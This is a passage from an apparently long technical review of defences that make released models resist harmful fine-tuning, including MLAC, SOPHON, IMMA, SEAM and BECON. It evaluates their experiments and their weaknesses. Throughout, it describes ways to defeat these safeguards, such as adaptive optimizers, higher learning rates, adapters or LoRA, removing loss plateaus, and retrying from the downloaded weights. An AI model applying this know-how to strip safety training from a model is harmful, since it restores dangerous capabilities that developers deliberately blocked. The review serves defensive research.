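*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls such a level region a plateau and argues that a large condition number is not enough by itself. Zheng's inequality gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so the error can fall quickly even when the limit falls slowly. In the network with features $t$ and $ws$, an error that lay entirely along $v_1$ would vanish in one step despite the condition number of 10,000. The paper derives a lower limit on the remaining loss, and this limit is higher when the harmful gradients are small.

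A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues answer this objection with a pair of inequalities:

$$\frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{2\sigma_{\max}} \;\le\; L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\|\nabla L\|^2}{2\sigma_{\min}}$$

$L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. Only the right-hand side could show that a small gradient means the task is nearly solved, and it is too loose to show much when $\sigma_{\min}$ is close to zero. The analysis assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true of large networks or even of the saddle example, so it is better as a guide than as a guarantee.

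The experiments with BECON are more persuasive. BECON's plateau term penalizes any drop in the harmful loss after one small harmful training step, while its curvature terms try to widen the range of curvatures. The test attack fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a mix of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. After the attack, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. The curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. Before the attack, the BECON model gave harmful answers only 0.67% of the time, so its small harmful gradients were not the result of having already learned the harmful task.

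When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on harmful data only, the result resembled the saddle example. The rate of harmful answers was 1.0% after five passes through the data, 3.4% after ten, 27.5% after twenty and 50.2% after fifty. A learning rate five times higher raised the rate from 1.0% to 34.3%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

A true local optimum would be a stronger barrier than a plateau or a saddle, since small gradient steps would never leave it. Rosati and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on one. Theoretical work on deep networks suggests that bad local optima are rare, searching for them is computationally intractable, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the gradient steps.

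Rosati and colleagues found signs of plateaus in existing defences. When three defended language models withstood attacks, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. The researchers then scaled up the strongest directions in 20 layers of each model tenfold and inserted extra layers that cancelled the effect on the model's answers, which made the loss surface steeper without changing those answers. Before this change, a model protected by a method called RepNoise had not reached 60% accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge after 510 training steps. Afterwards, it took about 26. None of these defences is MLAC, so the results show only that plateaus can occur in large networks and that an attacker can remove them.

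The developer also has to choose $K$ before the release, while the attacker sets the length of the real attack afterwards, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) points out. A larger $K$ makes the simulation less likely to count a failed defense as a success. With 60 inner steps, MLAC would have registered the saddle start as a failure. But a larger $K$ can't create a flat region where the loss surface has none, and in the bowl it only showed how little there was to block.

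## The gender identification experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on one small network, one dataset of short biographies and one pair of tasks. They trained the network to identify the profession of the person in a biography, while making it hard for anyone to fine-tune it to identify the person's gender. They then attacked the network with fine-tuning runs up to about 60 times as long as the ones MLAC had simulated.

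### Biographies with two labels

The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), a study of discrimination in hiring software. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that start with a name and an occupation, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They collected 397,340 English biographies, most about a paragraph long, covering 28 occupations, from professors (118,400 biographies) to rappers (1,406). They removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

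Every biography also has a gender label, either male or female, which the software that Microsoft published for rebuilding the dataset assigns from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves out people who are neither. They used the label to check whether occupation classifiers treat men and women differently, and found that the classifiers do. A simple classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data but only 54.5% of the female ones.

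The dataset suited an experiment on task blocking because each biography was labeled with both a profession and a gender. Mitchell and colleagues chose profession classification as the desired task, since a recruitment website might reasonably sort biographies this way, and gender identification as the harmful one. They called the experiment a demonstration, but they also saw a real danger that software that infers religion, sexual orientation or another identity from text could do serious harm in countries where minorities face persecution.

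Profession and gender are correlated in the test data, which limits how well any defence can do. Only 14.6% of the surgeons were women, so anyone who knows that a biography describes a surgeon can guess "male" and be right about 85% of the time. An attacker can do this without fine-tuning the model, by reading off the predicted profession and guessing the gender that is more common in it. So a model that predicts professions well will always reveal something about gender, and MLAC could at best block the rest.

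### Replacing the pronouns

On the original text, even a randomly initialized network passed 90% accuracy after ten examples, since it only had to detect whether a biography contained "he" or "she". Replacing the pronouns with neutral ones made the task harder but still possible. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier deleted first names and titles such as "Mr" as well as pronouns, then trained gender classifiers on 42,000 biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations. Their best classifier was still right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most revealing words included "women", "husband" and "mother".

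A pretrained network should have a head start on clues like these. Its training text used "husband" and "mother" in many sentences, so it already encodes some of how they relate to other words. An untrained network has to learn each word from the attacker's few examples, and many of the useful words will not appear in them.

It is unclear whether the first names stayed in the text. Mitchell and colleagues mention replacing only the pronouns, but they also describe the result as similar to the dataset's own censored text, which has no first names. If the names stayed, much of the pretrained network's advantage may have come from knowing which names usually belong to women. MLAC would then have blocked a narrower kind of knowledge than the phrase "gender identification" suggests.

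### A network with two layers

BERT-tiny is one of 24 small versions of BERT that Turc, Chang and colleagues trained for people whose computers have little memory or processing power (*Well-Read Students Learn Better*, 2019).

| | BERT-tiny | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 12 |
| Numbers used to represent each token | 128 | 768 |
| Weights in total | 4.4 million | 110.1 million |
| Weights inside the layers (approximate) | 0.4 million | 85 million |

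The last row follows from the sizes that Turc and colleagues list for networks with the same width but different numbers of layers. At BERT-tiny's width, ten extra layers add 2 million weights, so its two layers account for only about 0.4 million. Nearly all its other weights are in a lookup table that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. BERT-tiny has 25 times fewer weights than BERT-base in total, but about 200 times fewer in the part that processes sentences.

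Turc and colleagues found that pretraining remained important even for compact models, so BERT-tiny's pretraining gave an attacker an advantage for MLAC to remove. That advantage was probably modest compared with what a large language model would offer.

The amount of computation required helps explain the choice of such a small network. Mitchell and colleagues ran MLAC for 50,000 outer steps on the training portion of the biographies, with 16 inner steps each. That comes to 800,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, and the meta-gradient had to be computed through every one of them.

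### The attacks

After this training, Mitchell and colleagues attacked the finished model as follows:

1. They drew 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies with gender labels from the validation set, which MLAC had not trained on.
2. They fine-tuned the model on those biographies 50 times. Each trial used a different combination of learning rate, batch size, maximum number of steps and frozen layers. A search algorithm used the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones, and the longest runs took 1,000 steps.
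3. They measured each trial's accuracy on the whole evaluation set and kept the best.
4. They repeated the search six times, with new random seeds and new biographies.

That makes 1,200 fine-tuning runs for each model across the four data sizes. The number of trials compares well with current practice. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models' resistance to tampering, uses sweeps of 40 trials, though each involves a model about two thousand times larger.

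Step 3 favors the attacker. Someone who really had only 20 labelled biographies might train on ten and use the other ten to compare recipes. Accuracy measured on ten biographies has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so a bad recipe would often look better than a good one. With an evaluation set of about 99,000 biographies, the size of the original dataset's test portion, the standard error is under 0.2 points, and the attacker nearly always picks the right recipe.

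Mitchell and colleagues say this choice puts their defence at a disadvantage. It clearly does when measuring the attacker's accuracy, which can only go up with better tuning. The disadvantage is less clear in the comparison they care about most, between the blocked model and random weights, because the random network gets the same tuning. If random weights depend more on good settings than MLAC's weights do, the generous search would make the block look better than it is.

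### What the results rule out

The gender results appear only in charts, so the accuracies here are approximate. The vertical axis runs from 55% to 80%. In LabHC's *Bias in Bios*, a slightly smaller public copy of the dataset, 53.9% of the biographies describe men, so a classifier that always answered "male" would score just below the bottom of that axis. Pretraining therefore can't have improved accuracy by much more than 25 points at any data size, and probably improved it by less at most of them.

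The main finding is that the MLAC model was almost no better for the attacker than random weights at any of the four data sizes, which ranged from 20 to 200 biographies.

Adversarial censoring made no visible difference. The attacker did about as well as with no defence at all.

This failure also rules out the explanation that MLAC worked only because long training on professions made the network forget anything useful about gender. The censored model also specialised in professions, yet it kept its full advantage on gender. As a further check, the experiment included a BERT-tiny with ordinary fine-tuning on professions.

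The number of simulated fine-tuning steps in MLAC's inner loop mattered a great deal. The researchers compared 0, 4 and 16 steps, and found that 16 were enough to bring the attacker's performance close to that of fine-tuning from random weights. Training with 16 steps protected the model against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

The toy network that starts near a saddle point looked blocked after 30 steps but had learned the task by step 60. If BERT-tiny had only been slow to start in the same way, a tuned attack with 1,000 steps should have had time to get past the slow part. So MLAC did more than briefly delay learning, at least for an attacker with 200 biographies or fewer.

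The blocked model may have learned the attacker's biographies perfectly but failed to generalise to new ones. With batches of 20, a run of 1,000 steps goes through 200 biographies 100 times, which is often enough for a network to memorise them. The loss during fine-tuning would then have looked fine, whereas the researchers' sketch of the loss surface suggests that the attacks got stuck at a saddle point or a poor local optimum. Mitchell and colleagues measured accuracy on new biographies, which is what an attacker cares about. Accuracy on the attacker's own biographies would have shown which explanation was right.

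Calibration, which stops a model from hiding the answer by reversing it, helped only a little. Mitchell and colleagues pooled the results for all the inner-loop depths and concluded that it "may mildly improve blocking". Reversed answers were apparently not a big problem in practice, perhaps because the adversary's trained head already prevented most of them.

Finally, the MLAC model was still good at identifying professions. It did better than a pretrained BERT-tiny that had seen only a few labelled examples of the task. This is unsurprising, since MLAC trains on profession labels at every one of its 50,000 steps, and the researchers say they expected it. They used separate data for the final tuning and testing, so the model wasn't just remembering its training biographies. The comparison shows that the defence didn't ruin the model, but measuring how much performance was lost would require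 a BERT-tiny trained on the same profession labels for just as long without any blocking. Mitchell and colleagues say that nearly all their models kept their performance on professions, which suggests that the loss was small.

### How precise is "near random"?

The charts show 95% confidence intervals from only six repeats. If the attacker's accuracy typically varied by three points between repeats, a difference of up to about four points between two averages could easily be due to chance. The blocked model may therefore have kept a small advantage that the experiment could not detect. A four-point advantage would matter little if pretraining raised accuracy by 20 points, but more if it raised accuracy by only eight.

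The repeats also cover only one source of variation. Mitchell and colleagues describe repeating the attacker's search with new seeds and new biographies, but not the 50,000 steps of MLAC. The intervals therefore reflect how much luck matters to the attacker, but not whether a second developer who ran MLAC from the beginning would get an equally well-blocked model. Results could vary between MLAC runs because training with opposed objectives can be unstable, as the work on adversarial censoring had shown.

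### A block on gender, or general damage?

The most serious gap in the design is that nobody fine-tuned the blocked model on a third task.

MLAC's objective protects only the profession task, so training may have erased most of BERT-tiny's general knowledge of English along with its knowledge of gender.

The published charts are consistent with either specific or general damage to the blocked model. If the damage was specific, the model would still learn to sort film reviews from a few examples about as well as an ordinary BERT-tiny. If it was general, the model would do no better on film reviews than one with random weights. The difference matters to developers because people download pretrained models mostly to fine-tune them for their own tasks. Mitchell and colleagues left testing whether the model remains easy to fine-tune for desired tasks to future work.

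The failure of adversarial censoring shows that profession training alone leaves the knowledge in place. It does not settle this question, though, because the 16-step version alters the network's weights much more strongly and could do much more damage.

### The attacker's data

The attacker's biographies were new to the model, so MLAC had not merely blocked the ones it trained on. But they came from the same collection as the defender's, with the same source web archive, labelling rule and replaced pronouns. A government that wanted to infer gender from social media posts would be using quite different text. Barrett and colleagues had found that classifiers for gender and age often rely on quirks of one collection of tweets, and MLAC's block could similarly depend on quirks of the biographies.

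The defender also had far more data. If the researchers kept the original split, MLAC trained on about 258,000 labelled biographies, more than a thousand times as many as any attacker had.

A real attacker would probably have little reason to stop at 200 examples for this task, because the labels come from pronouns and a program can produce them. Microsoft estimates that its code can rebuild the whole dataset in about four days on a 64-core machine. An attacker could do the same, then replace the pronouns, and have several hundred thousand examples. With that much data, the amount of computation required would matter more, and the experiment didn't measure it. Labels for religion or sexual orientation are much harder to collect automatically, so a limit of 200 examples is more realistic for the harms that motivated the work than for gender identification, which served as a proxy for them.

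### Attacks that add new weights

All the attacks used ordinary fine-tuning, in which the attacker adjusts some or all of the weights that the developer released. Two common alternatives leave those weights unchanged. The attacker can insert small new layers, called adapters, and train only those, or use prefix tuning, which trains a short list of extra inputs that the network processes along with the text. "Self-Destructing Models" lists both as stronger attacks for future work.

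MLAC's training does not specifically guard against attacks that add new weights. It searches for starting weights from which gradient steps on those same weights work badly for the attacker, and added weights can give the attacker new directions to move in. For example, the two-weight toy network, whose output is $abX$, learned almost nothing in 16 steps when both weights started at 0.01. Adding a third weight $c$, starting at 0, changes the output to $(ab + c)X$. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the loss then falls from 0.5 to about 0.017 in 16 steps, because the slope along $c$ is steep even where the slopes along $a$ and $b$ are almost flat.

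The toy example is unfair to the defence in one way: $c$ solves the task without the released weights, so an attacker could have trained it without them. A real adapter depends on the features around it. It may have few useful features to draw on if MLAC has removed them, but it may reach them easily if MLAC has only made them hard to reach by fine-tuning.

Mitchell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the frozen layers, but they did not test any kind of attack that MLAC had not prepared for. Later evidence suggests that this omission matters. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes another defence that simulates attacks during training, and its tests included 26 attacks on the biosecurity safeguards alone. These attacks varied in optimizer, learning rate, dataset and whether they trained all the weights or only a few. The defence held up unevenly against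 methods that train only a few weights and against some learning rates outside the range it had trained on.

### Was meta-learning "genuinely necessary"?

Mitchell and colleagues infer from the comparison of inner-loop depths that a meta-learning process is "genuinely necessary" to impede the harmful task. Because the comparison changes only the number of simulated steps, it is strong evidence that MLAC needs its inner loop. The experiment had too few baselines to show that every successful defence needs one. The only baselines were random weights, an untouched BERT-tiny, a BERT-tiny with ordinary profession training, and adversarial censoring.

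The experiment does not show which part of MLAC's inner loop produces the resistance to fine-tuning. The sixteen inner steps train the simulated attacker's head further, and they also change the feature extractor. The first effect has nothing to do with meta-learning how the feature extractor responds to fine-tuning. Elazar and Goldberg had found that a censoring adversary can fail simply because it is weaker than a classifier trained later. A version of MLAC whose inner loop trained only the head, as ANIL does for MAML, would have separated the two effects. If that version had failed, the case for simulating full fine-tuning would be much stronger.

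Testing a first-order version, which skips the second derivatives, would also have been informative. If it had blocked gender identification equally well, developers could have avoided much of the computation that limited the experiment to such a small network.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), which Mitchell and colleagues cite, used the same biographies to test another way of removing gender from BERT. Removing a single direction from BERT's final features made gender hard to predict from them, whereas an earlier method needed about 100 rounds of removal. I would not expect this to survive full fine-tuning, because the method leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

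 Still, it would have been a tougher rival than the censoring method from 2015, which made no difference at all.

As a much simpler baseline, the developer could also have trained a randomly initialized BERT-tiny to predict professions from the roughly 258,000 labelled biographies and released that. This model would have had no general pretraining for an attacker to exploit, although it might have learned clues about gender from the biographies. If it had matched MLAC on both tasks, there would have been little reason to start from a pretrained model and run 800,000 simulated steps to remove most of what it had learned in pretraining.

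Later work made much larger models resistant without an inner loop. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models whose developers filtered unwanted material out of the pretraining data. These models appeared to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier researchers had tried against their own defences. Filtering can't help a developer who starts from a pretrained model, as Mitchell and colleagues did, and it would not work for gender, which is present in almost all writing about people. But for narrower subjects, a developer who controls pretraining can use filtering instead of meta-learning.

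## Non-fine-tunable, immunized and self-destructive models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues took their BERT-tiny result as evidence that a blocked initialization exists, meaning a set of starting weights that makes the harmful task hard to learn but keeps the desired task easy. A result from one two-layer text classifier is weak evidence for this. Between 2023 and 2025, three other groups looked for similar weights in image classifiers, image generators and chatbots. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, called the goal immunization. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, called it non-fine-tunable learning. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, used almost the same name as Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues' "self-destructing models" but meant something different by it.

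| Notion | What should fail | Baseline | What must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task blocking | Learning the harmful task | Random weights, with the same data and search budget | Good predictions on desired tasks, or the ability to learn them |
| Non-fine-tunable learning | Doing well on a restricted kind of data, before or after fine-tuning | Training from scratch | Performance on the original task |
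| Immunization | Learning a chosen concept | The same model without immunization, after the same fine-tuning | The ability to learn other concepts |
| Self-destructive language model | Learning harmful behaviour while keeping general ability | An undefended model after the same attack | General ability, and the ability to learn harmless tasks |

### SOPHON: worse than starting from scratch

Non-fine-tunable learning is the closest of these to task blocking. Deng and colleagues want fine-tuning on the restricted data to take at least as much effort as training from scratch. If an attacker does better than that, but worse than with the unprotected model, they call it a partial success for the attacker. Their objective is

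$$\min_\theta\;\; \mu\,L_{\text{original}}(\theta)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{f}\,L_{\text{restricted}}\big(f(\theta)\big)$$

where $f$ is a randomly drawn fine-tuning recipe, $f(\theta)$ is the model it produces, and $\mu$ sets how much the original task counts. Apart from $\mu$, this is nearly the same as MLAC's outer objective.

SOPHON, named after a device that sabotages Earth's science in a novel by Cixin Liu, handles the two terms in alternation:

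1. **Suppression.** Draw a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size, and either keep the model's final layer or replace it. Fine-tune a copy on restricted data for 50 steps, score it after every step, and update the original so that those scores get worse.
2. **Reinforcement.** Train the original for one ordinary step on its own task.

Deng and colleagues repeated this 800 times. MLAC learns one good learning rate for its simulated attacker, while SOPHON samples many. SOPHON also omits the second derivatives, as first-order MAML does. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues never tested that shortcut, and SOPHON's results suggest that blocking harmful fine-tuning doesn't require the full meta-gradient.

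The minus sign in the objective made training unstable. If $p$ is the probability that a classifier gives to the right answer, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the right answer's score has size $1-p$. This suits ordinary training, because the gradient shrinks as the answers improve. But when training tries to raise the loss, the gradient grows as the model gets worse, from 0.5 when $p$ is 50% to 0.99 when $p$ is 1%, and the loss has no upper limit. In several of Deng and colleagues' runs, the loss jumped abruptly or became NaN (not a number).

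They therefore replaced the negated loss with one that training can minimise in the normal way. They offer two versions for classifiers with $C$ possible answers:

$$L_{\text{inverse}} = -\ln(1-p), \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\ln(C\,p_j)$$

The gradient of the inverse loss has size $p$, the probability of the right answer, so it shrinks to 0.01 when that probability falls to 1%. The uniform loss is lowest when every answer has the same probability, and its gradient also vanishes there. Deng and colleagues used these losses more than 200 times and saw no instability.

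The inverse loss brings back a problem that MLAC's calibration step was meant to solve. It is lowest when the right answer gets zero probability, so with two possible answers an attacker can reverse the model's output to recover the right one. With ten answers the model reveals less, because ruling one out leaves nine. The uniform loss avoids this problem, but it ignores the labels, so it suppresses every way of classifying the restricted images. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to block racial profiling from photos of faces. Of the two losses, only the inverse loss could leave gender classification of the same photos intact.

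For the main test they took CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights, trained it on ten easy classes of photographs called ImageNette, and blocked CIFAR-10. The attacker had tens of thousands of labelled images, not 200 biographies. These are the accuracies after 20 passes through the data, where guessing scores 10%:

| Starting point | Fine-tune everything | New final layer, fine-tune everything | New final layer, train only that layer |
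|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| SOPHON model | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

A network trained from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy. MLAC had reduced its attacker's performance to about the level of starting from random weights, but here starting from the released weights was much worse than training from scratch. Accuracy on ImageNette fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%. The protection also worked on four other restricted datasets and four other networks, and no protected model exceeded 20%.

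The image generator was a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to a picture. Here the replacement loss pushes the predictions towards zero. Deng and colleagues trained the generator on small photos of objects and animals and blocked it from learning celebrity faces. After 20 passes, the protected model's error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Its error on the original pictures rose slightly, from 0.478 to 0.500.

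All those attacks used one optimizer, Momentum, at a single learning rate. When Deng and colleagues switched to optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, the block became much weaker. After 50 passes, the protected classifier reached 78.8% with Adadelta and 75.6% with Adam. Adagrad averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so apparently some runs overcame the block and others did not. SOPHON already simulates Adam in training, but for 50 steps, whereas this attack ran for about 12,500. The toy network that started near a saddle point failed in the same way.

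The attacker's target accuracy determines whether this counts as a block under the 2023 definition. With Adadelta, a network trained from scratch reached 59.7% in five passes, while the protected model needed 20 to reach 56.4%. An attacker satisfied with 56% is therefore better off training from scratch. But the best protected models ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, so an attacker who wants 75% is still better off fine-tuning the protected model for longer. Deng and colleagues estimate that the extra accuracy takes about ten times the effort. Under the default recipe, the unprotected model led training from scratch by 22 points, so an attacker who trained for longer recovered perhaps half of that lead.

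Deng and colleagues credit MAML but do not cite MLAC, so they seem to have arrived at almost the same algorithm independently. SOPHON is therefore a useful check on the 2023 result. It supports the claim that weights can be worse than random for a whole family of recipes while remaining good at their original task, in networks up to 12 times the size of BERT-tiny. It also shows how much the claim depends on which recipes the family includes. Like the MLAC experiment, it leaves open whether the protected model can still learn a harmless new task, since non-fine-tunable learning requires only good performance on the old one.

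### IMMA: a poor place to start learning a concept

A user can teach an open text-to-image model to copy a living artist's style from a small set of pictures. Earlier defences such as Glaze and Mist make tiny changes to the pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing, but that leaves the work to the artists. Zheng and Yeh wanted the developer to do it, once, before releasing the model. Their two-level objective is

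$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta,\phi^*;\,x_1)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*=\operatorname*{argmin}_\phi\; L(\theta,\phi;\,x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate batches of pictures of the unwanted concept, $\theta$ is the weights the developer controls, and $\phi$ is whatever the attacker trains. The lower level simulates the attacker by finding the best $\phi$. The upper level then changes $\theta$ so that even this $\phi$ gives poor pictures.

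The attacker's $\phi$ may be some of the model's own weights or new ones. In LoRA, the attacker adds small matrices to the model's layers and trains only those. In Textual Inversion, they train only the embedding of one new word. IMMA can therefore prepare a model for attacks that add weights, a case Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had left for future work.

Solving the lower level fully in every round would take too much computation, so Zheng and Yeh take a single gradient step. They compensate by carrying the attacker's weights over between rounds, so the simulated attacker keeps improving. Without this carry-over, the real attack succeeded.

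Unlike MLAC's objective, IMMA's has no term for the tasks the model should keep. The main limit on damage to those tasks is that IMMA changes only the cross-attention layers, where the model combines the text with the image. When Zheng and Yeh dropped the lower level and only maximised the loss, the model produced poor images even after being adapted to a different, harmless object. The one-weight bowl example had the same problem at $K=0$.

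The clearest results are on relearning. Zheng and Yeh began with versions of Stable Diffusion from which another method had erased one kind of object, such as parachutes or churches. They immunized each version with 20 pictures of the object, then attacked it with LoRA and 20 different pictures. An image classifier judged how often the model could draw the object again:

| | Erased object | Other objects |
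|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 1.3% | 70.6% |
| After erasure and LoRA | 45.5% | not reported |
| After erasure, IMMA and LoRA | 2.2% | 49.3% (before LoRA) |

These are averages over ten objects. The figure for parachutes fell from 91.0% without immunization to 0.0% with it, and the figure for churches fell from 73.4% to 11.8%. The figure for cassette players was only 2.0% without immunization, so there was little to block.

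Zheng and Yeh compare the immunized model with an unimmunized one, which is an easier test than the 2023 comparison with random weights. The difference probably doesn't matter here, because nobody can train an image generator from scratch on 20 pictures. Random weights would score about zero, and 2.2% is close to that. But the 2.2% comes from one fixed recipe, without a search for the best one.

The damage to other objects is harder to excuse. A developer will probably not release a model if immunizing it against garbage trucks cuts its accuracy on the other nine objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. They were more successful at preserving the ability to learn other objects. When they taught models new objects from four to six photos, immunization affected the target object more than the others in every test.

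How well immunization worked depended on what the attacker trained. By one measure, it reduced the similarity between the generated pictures and the target object by 37% when the attacker used Textual Inversion. With DreamBooth, which retrains some of the model's existing layers, the reduction was 12%, and the immunized model reproduced a chair and a lighthouse slightly better than the ordinary model did. Retraining existing weights was therefore the harder attack for IMMA to stop, whereas the MLAC experiment had suggested that adapters and other added weights were the greater concern.

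Zheng and Yeh also cite MAML but not MLAC. Their work extends the evidence to a generative model with around a billion weights, though only for one concept at a time and a few standard recipes. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace this line of research back to task blocking. They tested IMMA and three other methods and concluded that existing immunization cannot reliably protect a released model.

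### Making the definition of immunization exact

IMMA had no precise definition of an immunized model, as Zheng and colleagues noted in 2025 in their study of condition numbers, which Yeh co-wrote. They supplied one for an attacker who freezes the feature extractor and trains a linear head. Let $\kappa_h$ and $\kappa_o$ be the condition numbers that this attacker's head faces on the harmful and the original task. A feature extractor $\theta$ is immunized if

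$$\kappa_h(\theta) \gg \kappa_h(\text{none}), \qquad \kappa_o(\theta) \le \kappa_o(\text{none})$$

and the model still does about as well as before on the original task. "None" means that the head works on the raw input with no feature extractor at all. This brings back a baseline much like the one from 2023, since an immunized extractor has to be worse for the attacker than having no pretrained model. The second condition is new. It requires that the original task be no slower to *learn*.

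The definition also gives a score, which is the factor by which $\kappa_h$ rises divided by the factor by which $\kappa_o$ changes. On a dataset of house prices, Zheng and colleagues' method scored 356. A version of IMMA scored 2, because it raised the harmful task's condition number by a factor of 7 but also raised the original task's by a factor of 3.5.

They then tried their method on a vision transformer, a large image network, with car recognition as the harmful task. The score was about 35, and accuracy on the original task rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8%. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the score was 3.5 and accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. These tests compared the immunized network with the ordinary pretrained one, so the results don't show that an attacker would be better off with raw pixels. The definition also doesn't cover an attacker who retrains the feature extractor,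 the attack that made MLAC necessary. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* later set the stricter requirement that immunization must hold when the attacker chooses the settings and has a certain training budget.

### SEAM and the second meaning of self-destruction

A self-destructing model in the 2023 sense still works after an attack but fails to learn the harmful task. Wang and colleagues' method, SEAM, instead trains a language model so that fine-tuning it on harmful examples also destroys its general ability.

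Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on benign ones. An attacker's step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_h$, and for small steps the benign loss $L_b$ becomes

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_h)\;\approx\; L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\|g_h\|\,\|g_b\|\cos(g_h,g_b)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. If both gradients have length 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a harmful step lowers the benign loss by 0.1 in the first case and raises it by 0.1 in the last. SEAM adds the cosine to the training loss, so that training pushes it towards −1:

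$$L_{\text{unlearn}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}+\beta\cos(g_h,g_b)$$

$L_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to decline harmful requests, and $L_{\text{unlearn}}$ raises the loss on harmful answers. SEAM needs the unlearning term because the cosine measures only the direction of the gradients, while the change in benign loss also depends on their length. A well-trained model has a short benign gradient, so each harmful step may do little damage at first. Unlearning moves the model further from harmful behaviour, so the attacker has to take more steps, which do more damage in total.

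SEAM has no inner loop, so it shapes the gradients only at the released weights, not at the weights reached during an attack. Training the cosine term would still require second derivatives, which Wang and colleagues avoid by computing each gradient at two slightly different sets of weights and using the difference. Adding the term roughly tripled training time.

They tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B, which has about 1,600 times as many weights as BERT-tiny. The attack used 1,000 harmful examples and 250 steps. Harmfulness is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers to harmful requests, and ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 25%. Each figure is an average over 20 repeats:

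| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Before the attack, the SEAM model's ability was about 51%, almost the same as the ordinary model's. A weak attack left the model harmless and its ability mostly intact, while a strong attack reduced the model to guessing. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer hurt the model's ability, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the collapse.

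Harmless fine-tuning still worked. After training on film reviews, the SEAM model scored 94.4% and the ordinary model 94.0%. On school maths problems, they scored 17.3% and 18.8% respectively. These results rule out the explanation that SEAM had made the weights hard to train in general. The MLAC experiment lacked this test.

Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on half of the categories of harm and attacked it with the other half. The weakest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and ability at 49.7%, so the model narrowly counts as compromised under their criterion, which requires harmfulness above 10% and ability above 30%. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%. They leave attackers who deliberately try to preserve the model's abilities to future research, although these are the obvious attackers to worry about.

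*A Few Steps Further* gives the two meanings separate names. It classes MLAC as "anchoring", which keeps the harmful loss high, and SEAM as "self-destruction", which lets the harmful loss fall but makes general ability fall with it. The two types differ in their goal, not in whether training simulates an attack. A method called CTRAP simulates one harmful step, as MLAC might, but then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary questions with a fixed error message. SEAM does some of both, since the weak attacks in the table failed without wrecking the model. *A Few Steps Further* also kept attacking models protected by six defences of both types, though not by MLAC or SEAM, and every model ended up more harmful than at release.

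Which kind of self-destruction is more useful depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon needs it to write and reason, so a collapse in general ability ruins the attack. A government that wants to sort biographies by gender needs only an accurate classifier and would not care if the model lost its other abilities. Only the 2023 kind of self-destruction helps against that attacker. In either case, an attacker whose model collapses loses one training run, but can reload the original weights from the downloaded file and try a gentler recipe.

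Wang and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with introducing self-destructive models, but argue that its models remain vulnerable to high learning rates and large harmful datasets because nothing ties the harmful task to the benign one. They did not run MLAC, because they consider TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, an improved version of it for language models. SEAM's results therefore don't show how MLAC would have done on Llama-2-7B. They are evidence that a developer can choose the starting weights of a model with 7 billion parameters so that harmful and harmless fine-tuning have very different effects. This is a weaker property than blocking the harmful task, but nobody had demonstrated it in BERT-tiny.

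## Does the result carry over to large language models?

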